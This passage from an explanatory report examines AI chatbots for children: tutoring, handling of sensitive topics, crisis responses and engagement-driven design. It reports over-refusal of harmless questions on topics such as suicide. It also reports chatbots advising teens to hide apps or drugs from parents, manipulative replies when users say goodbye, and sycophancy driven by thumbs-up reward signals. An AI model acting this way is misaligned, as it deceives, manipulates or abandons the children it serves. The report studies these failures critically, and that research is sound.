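The second question lets the child see that 4/10 can't be right, rather than just telling them they made a mistake. The last one tests whether the child can do without the help. The tutor shouldn't take every child through all seven steps. A child who already has 9/12 and is stuck on converting 1/6 needs one question, and asking about times tables would only annoy them.

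### When the tutor should simply tell

If a child is baking a cake and needs to add 3/4 of a cup of flour to 1/6 of a cup, the chatbot should say 11/12 and let them carry on baking. When it isn't clear whether the child is trying to learn fractions, the chatbot can ask, "Are you practising fractions, or do you just need the number?" Some children will give whichever reply gets them the answer, but it would be worse to treat every child as a cheat.

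A tutor should also tell the child things the child can't work out by thinking, such as what "denominator" means. If the child has worked out an answer and wants to know whether it is right, the tutor should tell them, as GPT Tutor did.

After two or three hints without progress, more hints are likely to lead to the obstructive kind of effort. The tutor could then work through a similar sum in full, such as 1/2 + 1/3 = 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6, before returning to the original. If that fails, it should solve the original too and offer a new one to try. GPT Tutor's prompt never allowed full solutions, but some evidence supports giving them at this point. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, those who received maths help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those who received no help. The Tennessee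 pupils who saw worked solutions after their mistakes also did nearly as well as those with an AI tutor.

### Children who want the answer anyway

A child who doesn't get the answer from one chatbot can get it from another in seconds. The trials provide little evidence about this, because the researchers mostly prevented it. In Turkey, a teacher and another member of staff watched the class to make sure nobody opened another website, which is supervision that most children don't have at home.

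The risk that a child will leave is a good reason for a tutor not to withhold the full explanation forever. Children have less reason to leave if they know they will get it after a few honest attempts. The risk is a weaker reason to give the answer at once, because some children ask for it only because that is the easiest thing to type, and would answer a short question if the tutor asked one. Schools can also make copying less rewarding by basing marks on work that pupils do in class without AI.

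### Pupils who find hints frustrating

A pupil has to know enough to use a hint. In the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung points out that learners often don't know what to ask, and so get little from an AI tutor that waits for questions. One pupil in Tennessee told Khanmigo, in the researchers' paraphrase, "just give me it I already got it wrong". The larger gains for stronger students in Sierra Leone are consistent with this concern.

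Making the chatbot more prominent may not be enough to get pupils to use it. In January 2026, Khan Academy began opening Khanmigo's chat window automatically, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. Making the first step easier seems more promising. In the experiment by Oreopoulos and colleagues, a "Help me get started" button offered two possible first steps, one of them a common mistake, so a pupil who couldn't put a question into words could still pick one.

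A tutor can also change the problem instead of the hint. The Hechinger Report describes a trial by Chung and others in which an AI tutor for the programming language Python chose problems to suit each student. These students did better in the final exam than students who all worked through the same sequence of problems. For the child stuck on 3/4 + 1/6, an easier sum such as 1/2 + 1/4 might help more than a fifth hint.

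Withholding answers can also work for struggling pupils. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of disadvantaged students, concludes that AI mentoring that does not give ready-made answers can help students manage their own learning, if it focuses on strategy and has clear rules for involving people.

### A child with a disability

For some children, effort that helps most of the class learn is only an obstacle. A child with dyslexia may understand fractions but be unable to read the word problem, so the tutor should read it aloud or shorten it. A child whose hands tire quickly shouldn't have to type out every step.

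The harder case is a child with dyscalculia, a lasting difficulty with numbers, who asks for 3/4 + 1/6 during a lesson on probability. The chatbot should give 11/12, because the arithmetic is keeping the child from the lesson. If the lesson is on fractions, the child may still want to learn them, but might do better with a worked example first, a picture that stays on the screen and fewer sums. The chatbot would also fail this child if it assumed they couldn't learn and gave only answers.

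The trials offer little guidance here. About 27% of the comparison pupils in Tennessee had a special-education designation, but that label covers very different needs. Oreopoulos and Low found no clear differences between groups of pupils, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out moderate differences.

A teacher or parent who knows the child could choose how soon the tutor gives full solutions. The child should also be able to ask for them sooner, without having to name or prove a diagnosis. Without that help, a child who can't get past the first line of a worksheet may give up. Some children without a disability would use the setting to avoid work, but a teacher can notice that and change it.

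## Sensitive topics at different ages

A tutor may hold back an answer so that the child can work it out, but a child who asks about death, sex or drugs usually can't work out the answer alone. On these topics, a chatbot has reason to hold back because the answer might frighten the child or help them do something dangerous. But if it holds back too much, the child may ask someone worse.

Age-appropriate handling means choosing among five responses.

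| Response | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Answer fully | A 13-year-old asks whether it is normal for one breast to grow before the other |
| Answer in simpler or partial form | A 5-year-old asks how the baby got into Mummy's tummy |
| Answer and point to a person | An 11-year-old asks whether periods should hurt this much |
| Decline and explain why | A 14-year-old asks how to buy vodka without ID |
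| Treat as an emergency | A 7-year-old has swallowed some of Grandma's tablets |

A chatbot should choose its response based on four things: the child's age, the apparent purpose of the question, the risk, and whether the child has a trusted adult to turn to. It should consider immediate danger first, because a child who has swallowed tablets needs urgent help whatever their age or reason. Next, it should consider whether the answer would help someone do something harmful. Age then mostly determines the wording and the amount of detail. If the purpose is unclear, the chatbot can ask one question or give an answer that is safe whatever the purpose.

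When a parent is nearby, a chatbot can leave more of the explanation of a sensitive topic to them. If the child has nobody to ask, or home is unsafe, the chatbot may have to explain more itself and help the child find someone else to talk to.

A chatbot will often know a child's age only roughly. Eichen and Leong explain that devices and app stores in California will pass on one of four age brackets, the lowest being "under 13". A 5-year-old and a 12-year-old would fall in the same bracket, so the chatbot would have to judge the child's age from their wording and start with a short answer that suits either age.

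### "What happens when you die?"

In a 1984 review, the psychologists Mark Speece and Sandor Brent divided children's understanding of death into three ideas: the dead can't come back, their bodies no longer work, and everyone dies. Most children grasp all three between about 5 and 7, so a 5-year-old may still think that a dead grandparent gets hungry. A chatbot could reply:

> When someone dies, their body stops working. They can't feel cold or hurt any more, and they can't come back. People believe different things about what happens after that. You could ask your family what they believe. What made you think about it?

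This answer is partial and refers the child to a person. It avoids saying that the dead are asleep, which could make a child afraid of bedtime, and it doesn't say whether there is a heaven.

A 10-year-old usually understands that death is permanent and may want to know how it happens or whether it hurts. The chatbot can explain that the heart and brain stop working, that doctors can often ease pain, and that religions disagree about an afterlife. If the child mentions that a grandparent is ill, the chatbot should turn to what the child is worried about.

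A 15-year-old who asks about death may be writing a philosophy essay, grieving or thinking about suicide. Without other signs of risk, the chatbot should answer the question fully. Replying to an essay question with a helpline number would be unhelpful, and might teach the teenager not to ask again. But if the teenager has also written that everyone would be better off without them, the chatbot should ask directly whether they are thinking of ending their life. If they are, it should find out whether they are in immediate danger and help them reach a person.

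In a 2005 trial, Madelyn Gould and colleagues tested whether asking about suicide plants the idea, as some adults fear. They gave 2,342 high-school students in New York State a survey with or without questions about suicide. The students who got the questions were no more distressed afterwards, and no more likely to report suicidal thoughts. The trial used a school survey rather than a chatbot, but the result is a good reason for chatbots not to avoid the question.

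### Puberty, eating, drugs and abuse

| Topic | Age 5 | Age 10 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puberty and sex | Say simply that a baby grows in the womb | Explain periods, erections and wet dreams in plain words | Explain contraception and consent fully; decline sexual roleplay |
| Eating and body image | "Am I fat?" Explain that bodies differ, and ask whether someone said so | Explain why growing bodies need food; suggest a parent or doctor before any diet | Decline a crash diet and ask about skipped meals; treat fainting as urgent |
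| Drugs | "Don't eat it. Show a grown-up." Emergency if swallowed | Explain briefly what a drug does and why it is risky | Explain effects and dangers; decline to help buy or hide it; emergency if a friend won't wake up |
| Abuse | Say it isn't the child's fault and name a kind of adult to tell today | Check for immediate danger and help choose a safe adult | Do the same, and explain consent, grooming and how to get help |

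Age is a poor guide to when a child needs to know about sensitive topics such as puberty. Some girls have their first period at 8 or 9, and a child who has just found blood needs a full answer even if children usually learn about periods later. Younger children benefit from learning the proper names for body parts, partly because they can then describe abuse more clearly.

How a chatbot should answer a question about food depends most on why the child is asking. A calorie figure is harmless in a biology assignment, but may become a target for a teenager with an eating disorder. Becker's Behavioral Health's *AI chatbots fail teen mental health tests* describes researchers posing as teenagers with symptoms that included disordered eating, and chatbots sometimes responding with diet and exercise tips. Under California's ban on attempting a diagnosis, a chatbot can still tell a teenager that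 fainting after skipped meals needs medical attention, but not that they have anorexia.

A chatbot can refuse to help a 15-year-old get or hide drugs and still explain which combinations are dangerous. The most useful thing it can tell them may be to call an ambulance for a friend who won't wake up, even if everyone at the party will get into trouble.

A 5-year-old may describe abuse as a "secret game" without knowing anything is wrong. The chatbot should not question the child in detail. Research on child witnesses has found that leading questions can distort young children's accounts, which could weaken a later investigation. The chatbot only needs to thank the child for telling, say that grown-ups shouldn't ask for secrets like that, and help the child think of a safe adult. California's law expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying, according to the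 text on GovBuddy.

### Kurian's "empathy gap"

In 2024 the education researcher Nomisha Kurian argued that chatbots have an "empathy gap", meaning that they are good at sounding empathetic but can badly misread a child's situation. Because a language model predicts text, its replies can stay fluent even when it misreads slang, a vague hint or a situation that was rare in its training. Children are also more inclined than adults to treat a chatbot as human. In one study that Kurian cites, children disclosed more about their mental health to a small humanoid robot than to a human interviewer. A chatbot's friendly manner may therefore encourage a child to confide things the chatbot can't handle, and make its bad advice more persuasive.

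In Kurian's best-known case, from 2021, a 10-year-old girl asked Amazon's voice assistant Alexa for a challenge. Alexa suggested a stunt it had found on the web, involving a coin and a live electrical plug. Her mother, who was there, shouted, "No, Alexa, no!" Alexa had correctly interpreted the girl's request but did not detect that the stunt could kill her.

In 2023 a tester posing as a 13-year-old told My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, about plans to have sex for the first time with a 31-year-old. My AI talked about waiting until you are ready, but also suggested candles and music. When another tester said that their parents wanted to delete Snapchat, it recommended an honest conversation and then explained how to move the app to a device the parents didn't know about. It also told a supposed 15-year-old how to hide alcohol and drugs at a party. Kurian points out that sensible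 and dangerous advice can appear in the same reply.

Kurian also discusses a hostile reply that Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave an adult user in 2023. The chatbot insisted that the year was 2022 and told the user, "You are wasting my time and yours." A child might take such a reply to mean that the chatbot disliked them. In a 2018 BBC test, popular mental health chatbots failed to recognise disclosures of child sexual abuse. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* quotes a mental health chatbot's reply to a user posing as a child who had been raped. The chatbot said this showed "how much you care" and called it "kind of beautiful".

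Kurian wants developers to test whether their systems understand children's speech, direct distressed children to human help, alert a person to serious risks and avoid claiming to have human feelings. Schools should also ask what a chatbot adds that a person couldn't provide. These are sensible requests even if the explanation behind them is incomplete.

The cases are weaker evidence about current chatbots. Alexa was not a language model at the time, as Kurian acknowledges, and most of the users were adults posing as children to look for failures. The theory also does not easily explain why some language models handle these conversations much better than others, since all of them learn from patterns in text.

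### Adults posing as teenagers in crisis

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 companion chatbots and 10 general assistants. One researcher posed as an adolescent in three conversations with each chatbot, facing suicidal thoughts in one, sexual assault in another and a substance use problem in the third. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

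| Rating | Companion chatbots | General assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Fully appropriate | 22% | 83% |
| Fully empathetic | 42% | 93% |
| Recognised the need for further care | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 11% | 73% |

The companion chatbots did worse even on empathy, although they are designed for companionship. In the sexual assault scenario, one chatbot told the victim, "I fear your actions may have attracted unwanted attention."

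Nine of the 15 companion services set a minimum age of 18, so their makers could say these conversations should never have happened. But only 9 of all 25 services had any age check, and asking for a date of birth counted as one. Brewster also cautioned in Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* that the study did not compare the chatbots with clinicians.

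In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, the psychiatrist Andrew Clark asked ten chatbots acting as therapists to endorse six bad ideas from fictional teenagers, such as dropping out or bringing a knife to school. They endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals (32%), and none of the ten opposed all six. Three supported a girl's wish to join her "AI friends" in eternity, a euphemism for suicide.

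Leading general-purpose chatbots also missed "breadcrumbs", or warning signs scattered through a conversation, and often looked for a medical explanation instead (Common Sense Media, 2025). They responded better than earlier models to explicit statements about suicide.

Nobody seems to have repeated the test by Brewster and colleagues exactly, but two larger studies have since tested newer models. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had a language model play six suicidal people, two of them teenagers, in 960 conversations. An AI judge flagged harmful behaviour, such as discouraging human contact or agreeing that a situation was hopeless. It raised at least five flags in 85% to 93% of conversations with three Character.AI characters, 77% with Replika and 83% with the general assistant Grok 4.3. The figures were 36% for Gemini 3.1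 Pro, 17% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5.

For the teenagers with suicidal thoughts but no plan, companion apps averaged 10.6 flags per conversation, compared with 4.2 for the general assistants. This supports the earlier finding, but Grok's results show that a general assistant isn't necessarily safer. The researchers included a bully among the Character.AI characters as an adversarial example. Six experts checked the judge's definitions, but the study doesn't report comparing the judge's ratings with human ones. Character.AI had also closed open-ended chat to minors by then, so a real teenager would have had to get past its age checks.

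*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at how teenagers talk. Twelve clinicians helped design the test, which covered 18 recent models from the main American and Chinese developers, among others. The researchers ran 32,555 conversations with a simulated teenager, based on 106 scenarios, and varied whether the teenager spoke openly, accepted help or argued with a refusal. Half of the conversations began with an instruction stating that the user was 13 to 17 and that safety came first.

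| What the chatbot had to do | Failed without the instruction | Failed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Avoid romantic or sexual exchanges | 26% | 5% |
| Avoid helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Respond to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Respond to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |

Telling a model that it is talking to a teenager made it much better at avoiding things the instruction discouraged, but no better at noticing a hint of suicide. With the instruction, overall failure rates ranged from 7.5% for Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

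These percentages probably make the chatbots look worse than they would in a typical conversation. The researchers counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario, and they tested the models directly, without the filters and alerts that a consumer app may add. An AI judge scored the replies, and it agreed only moderately well with clinicians on those where a criterion applied.

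Without the instruction, the models also failed about 12 percentage points more often on both substance misuse and mental health diagnosis when users argued with a refusal. This is worrying because teenagers commonly argue when told no.

Mock and colleagues tested part of Kurian's explanation using models that save their reasoning before they reply. When the reasoning didn't identify a risk, 66% of replies failed. When it identified the risk but didn't plan everything the situation required, 58% failed, compared with 14% when the plan was complete. Liao and colleagues found a similar pattern in Grok 4.3, which recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations but still often replied harmfully. Misunderstanding is therefore only part of the problem, because a model may recognise that a teenager is in danger and still not do what is needed.

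When models deliberately skipped a step, it was nearly always because the teenager had refused help. A counsellor would ask why the teenager refused, even though respecting a refusal is usually polite. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) describes research, not involving chatbots, in which gently addressing people's reasons for refusing help made them more likely to accept it. A chatbot could ask, "What are you worried would happen if you told someone?"

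### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to the encyclopaedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from telling his parents. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they are suing for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They also allege that OpenAI had technology to cut off requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

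On the day the suit was filed, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve. It answered the suit in court that November. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company as calling the death a tragedy that "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had recurring suicidal thoughts years before he first used it.

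Both accounts of the conversations could be partly true. A chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still discourage a teenager from confiding in a parent. No court has yet decided whether the chatbot caused his death, which is a separate and harder question.

In January 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', so the court could handle shared issues together, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The group had grown to 33 cases by December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

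A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter rules of product liability. The families argue that it is a product, and that its design is defective because OpenAI put emotional intimacy ahead of safety.

### When a chatbot refuses to talk

After cases like this, a company may be tempted to have its chatbot avoid sensitive topics altogether. Lawsuits and newspaper reports make the dangers of saying too much obvious, but nobody reports it when a chatbot refuses to answer a child's question and the child gives up.

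Suppose a 12-year-old asks whether the discharge in her underwear means she is ill. If the chatbot replies that it can't discuss sexual content, she doesn't learn that discharge is usually normal, and she may conclude that her question was dirty. A 15-year-old who can't get an answer about contraception may rely on a boyfriend's opinion or on pornography. Reviews of sex education have generally found that it doesn't lead teenagers to start having sex earlier, so the usual argument for refusing to answer is weak.

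Questions about identity often have nothing to do with sex. A 13-year-old who asks what "bisexual" means needs a definition, just as they would for "left-handed". The chatbot shouldn't tell the child which word fits them, but refusing to define "bisexual" would suggest that something is wrong with bisexual people.

Refusing to discuss sadness is probably the most dangerous kind of refusal. Zuromski and colleagues cite research in which many chatbots refused harmless questions such as "What is suicide?" They also describe a study in which only 4% of replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention advice, perhaps because developers had made the models too cautious. A teenager who writes "I've been sad for weeks" and immediately gets a helpline number may reasonably think the chatbot has ended the conversation.

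Saying too much can also do harm. A graphic answer about a murder may give a 7-year-old nightmares, and the chatbot can't take it back. This is mainly a reason to start with a short answer and let the child ask for more. If a child asks for help with something dangerous, the chatbot should decline to help but remain willing to talk about the subject. For example, it can refuse to write a starvation diet for a teenager and still ask why they want one.

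The new state laws may push companies the other way, because neither penalises a company whose chatbot refuses to explain periods. California's law has a helpful exception for information about abuse and bullying, but the exception doesn't mention puberty, identity or sadness. Although the law doesn't forbid those subjects, a cautious company may treat the exception as a list of what is safe to discuss.

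### Confidentiality and telling parents

A parent who knows a child is suicidal can stay in the room, remove dangerous things from the house and take the child to hospital, while a chatbot can do none of these. But a child who expects the chatbot to tell a parent may not mention suicidal thoughts at all, and then neither the parent nor the chatbot can help. Zuromski and colleagues list fear of parental notification among the barriers that keep suicidal young people from seeking help.

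The best evidence comes from medicine. In a 1997 trial, Carol Ford and colleagues had 562 Californian high-school students listen to a recording of a doctor's appointment. When the recording didn't mention confidentiality, 53% of students said they would return to that doctor. This rose to 62% when the doctor promised confidentiality with exceptions, and to 72% when the doctor promised it without exceptions. Hearing either promise also made students more willing to disclose sensitive information (46.5%, compared with 39% of those who heard no promise).

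In a 2002 survey by Diane Reddy and colleagues, 59% of girls at family planning clinics in Wisconsin said they would stop using some or all sexual health services, or delay tests or treatment, if the clinic had to tell their parents about prescribed contraceptives. Both studies were about clinics and measured what teenagers said they would do, and no comparable trial seems to exist for chatbots. Still, the studies suggest that an honest promise of confidentiality with exceptions keeps much of the benefit, and that telling parents about ordinary sexual health questions would deter many teenagers from asking.

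From July 2027, California's law will require a company that finds "a credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm to notify the child's parent, give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, or do both. Notifying the parent is an option if the child's account is linked to the parent's and the notice doesn't risk serious harm to the child. The company must then tell the child that it is notifying the parent. Children with linked accounts must also be told beforehand that a parent may hear about signs of risk.

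An earlier version of the bill was stricter. According to a California Legislature analysis, it imposed a duty to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of signs of a substantial risk, including risks other than self-harm. The California State Senate press release from the bill's author still describes "requiring notice to a parent" for a credible, imminent threat, but under the final text, a company could meet this duty with a helpline button every time. A company must notify a parent, where practicable, if it knows that a child has seriously self-harmed or died because of the conversations. This requirement has no explicit exception for a dangerous parent.

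The helpline option protects children who are afraid of their parents, but it may not help other children much. Zuromski and colleagues describe interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. None reported calling a crisis line that the chatbot had recommended. Nobody has published figures for children. The reviewers work for Crisis Text Line, which runs such a service, so they have little reason to understate its usefulness. They suggest testing a "warm handoff", in which the chatbot connects the young person directly to a counsellor.

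For families that link their accounts, OpenAI goes further than California's minimum requirements. When it introduced parental controls in September 2025, it said trained staff would review signs of acute distress and, if the concern was serious, alert the parent by email, text message and phone notification unless the parent had opted out. Parents would get only the information needed to keep the teenager safe, not the whole conversation. The company's teen principles, published that December, also call for extra care when a teenager asks to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

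Human review should reduce false alarms, but it can't catch warning signs that the software misses. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, cite a test in which even the best filter missed about a third of risky conversations. Reviewers may also be unable to tell whether a parent is dangerous, because a child who fears a beating might not mention it.

Telling the child before alerting the parent would therefore help, if there is time. California requires notice to the child but doesn't require that it come first. The chatbot could write, "I'm worried you could die tonight, so the company is going to contact your mum. Is there any reason that wouldn't be safe?" If the child says their mum hurts them, the company should contact a counsellor or emergency service instead. It shouldn't send any alert about a 14-year-old who only asked where to get condoms.

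## Where the targets conflict with engagement metrics

A chatbot that helps a teenager stop chatting at midnight, or tells a child that a story needs work, may get less use than one that doesn't. Companies notice such differences because they track engagement metrics, such as minutes of use per day and the share of users who return. A company can write all the targets into its specification and still drift away from them if it keeps releasing whichever version people use most.

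### How engagement shapes behaviour

The most detailed public account is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company trained models for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to get more people to engage with the characters and to engage more deeply.

Meta ran a seven-day A/B test on each new model, in which some randomly chosen users got the new version and others kept the current one. "Breadth" measured how regularly people used the characters, and "depth" measured how much they used them, counting only people who used them at all. Seven of the eight models released after the public launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

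Some of the changes along the way were plainly good for users. For example, the share of harmless requests the model refused fell from over 20% to under 5%. But Nie and colleagues report no measure of whether users were better off, and don't break down the results by age. A week is also too short to show whether a child is losing touch with friends.

Engagement also enters through the preference ratings used in training. Meta's raters ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were, and Meta trained a reward model on their rankings. It also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used these predictions to help select training examples. Meta decided against rewarding the chatbot directly for predicted thumbs-ups because users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them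 or wishing them good night, so the signal favoured flattery.

The third route is product features. A notification brings the child back, and a streak counts consecutive days of use and resets if the child misses one. Memory makes a chatbot harder to leave, because a new one would have no information about the child.

| Route | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Product tests | Meta tested models for engagement, and most releases raised it | Such tests favour versions that are worse for children |
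| Preference ratings | Meta's raters ranked replies by how engaging they were, and thumbs-ups favoured flattery | Children's ratings would have a similar or stronger effect |
| Notifications, streaks and memory | Apps offer these features, and some teenagers work hard to preserve a chatbot's memory | The features make children use chatbots more |

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) hints that a test that rewards long conversations might favor chatbots that express romantic interest or claim to be sentient. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Conversations also continued longer after a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations, and users who were already absorbed may have prompted such messages.

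### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company tests two ways of handling evening chats with teenagers. Under policy A, the chatbot keeps suggesting new topics. Under policy B, it wraps up once the teenager seems finished. Policy A yields 42 minutes of use a day and an average wellbeing score of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, while policy B yields 28 minutes and 0.62. The company combines the two measures:

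score = w × (minutes / 60) + (1 − w) × wellbeing

The weight on use is w, from 0 to 1. Policy A scores 0.50 + 0.20w and policy B scores 0.62 − 0.153w, so A scores higher once w exceeds about 0.34. A company could give wellbeing 65% of the weight and still choose policy A, which leaves teenagers worse off.

The threshold also depends on the units. If the company divides minutes by 120 instead of 60, A wins only when w exceeds about 0.51. An analyst could change the winner by rescaling the minutes, without anyone discussing how much a teenager's wellbeing matters. A company that doesn't measure wellbeing has in effect set w to 1.

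The time teenagers spend with a chatbot can be a reasonable measure of its usefulness at first, since they soon abandon a useless one. But once a company selects for time spent, it will also find ways to increase it that don't make the chatbot more useful. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them for control.

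Meta ran into the same problem in its own system. The reward model scored the twelfth version's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, an unusually high rate, but real users' engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Training had produced replies that scored well without engaging people. Meta caught the mistake because it also measured engagement directly. Similarly, a company that uses engagement as a stand-in for children's wellbeing will only find out that the two have diverged if it also measures wellbeing.

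*Sweet Little Lies* (2026) works out mathematically what an emotional-support chatbot would do if it cared only about engagement. In the model, users keep talking only if they think the chance that they are in a bad way is at least x. The chatbot's best strategy is to tell everyone who is in a bad way that they are, and to tell some of those who are fine the same thing. The share of fine users it can mislead is

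[p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − x) / x] × [(1 − α) / α]

where p is the share of users who really are in a bad way and α is how accurately users can judge this from their own feelings. If p is 0.3, x is 0.6 and users' own judgement is no better than a coin toss (α = 0.5), the chatbot can mislead about 29% of those who are fine. If α is 0.8, it can mislead only 7%. The model doesn't show that any real chatbot behaves this way. But it suggests that children who find it hard to read their own feelings would be easier to mislead.

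### When the user says goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. A language model posed as the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation to 37.4% of goodbyes on average, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

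The researchers then tried these tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye when told to, and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting.

| Chatbot's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
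| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" before the user goes | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written back, and in about three quarters of them the person said again that they were leaving. Many stayed polite, even to the chatbot that pretended to grab them. A young child who thinks the chatbot has feelings might find it even harder to leave.

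The effects are small in absolute terms, since even the most effective reply kept people for only about a minute and a half. The participants were all adults, and they said goodbye because the experiment told them to, so some may have been happy to continue.

De Freitas and colleagues don't know how the behaviour arises in real apps. They tested popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. Users create the characters on some apps, so a clingy reply might come from a character's description rather than from training for engagement. Advertising doesn't neatly explain the differences between apps either. PolyBuzz and Talkie carried ads and had the highest rates, but Chai also carried ads and had the lowest rate of the five apps.

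In a final experiment, 1,137 adults read one of these exchanges and rated the app. The needy and coercive replies made people more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. "One more thing" had no significant effect on either, although people recognised it as somewhat manipulative. Customer complaints might therefore discourage needy and coercive replies but not "one more thing", the tactic that works best.

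### The update OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

In an explanation quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because of good results in A/B tests.

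The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that ChatGPT's memory made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI said only that it had seen memory worsen the problem in some cases, and that it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

This is good evidence that ratings and product tests can outweigh people's misgivings about a model. It doesn't show that OpenAI was trying to maximise time spent, because a thumbs-up measures whether a user liked a reply. But optimising for satisfaction can cause much the same harm. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

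### Internal documents and the states' lawsuits

The internal documents made public so far give only partial evidence on whether companies knowingly chose engagement over children's interests. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal guidelines, which had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages. The guidelines show what Meta permitted but not whether engagement was the reason. Internal messages made public in January 2026, in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, show that child-safety staff objected to romantic AI characters. Meta said that the state had picked documents selectively.

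The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in OpenAI's tests were more likely to return daily to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. It also described an internal message from that October that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Most companies have such goals, and this one doesn't show that OpenAI was willing to harm anyone to reach it.

In October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of a report by the newsletter Platformer, the states' central claim is that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence.

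States suing OpenAI accuse it of breaking consumer-protection laws in pursuit of profit (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026).

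OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and age-specific protections. The Associated Press notes that all the allegations may concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is any safer.

No court has ruled on these allegations. If the cases go ahead, the states may be able to obtain OpenAI's test results and the reasons for its launch decisions, which would be much better evidence than the chatbot's behaviour alone.

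### Which targets reduce use

| Target | Likely effect on use | Basis |
|---|---|---|
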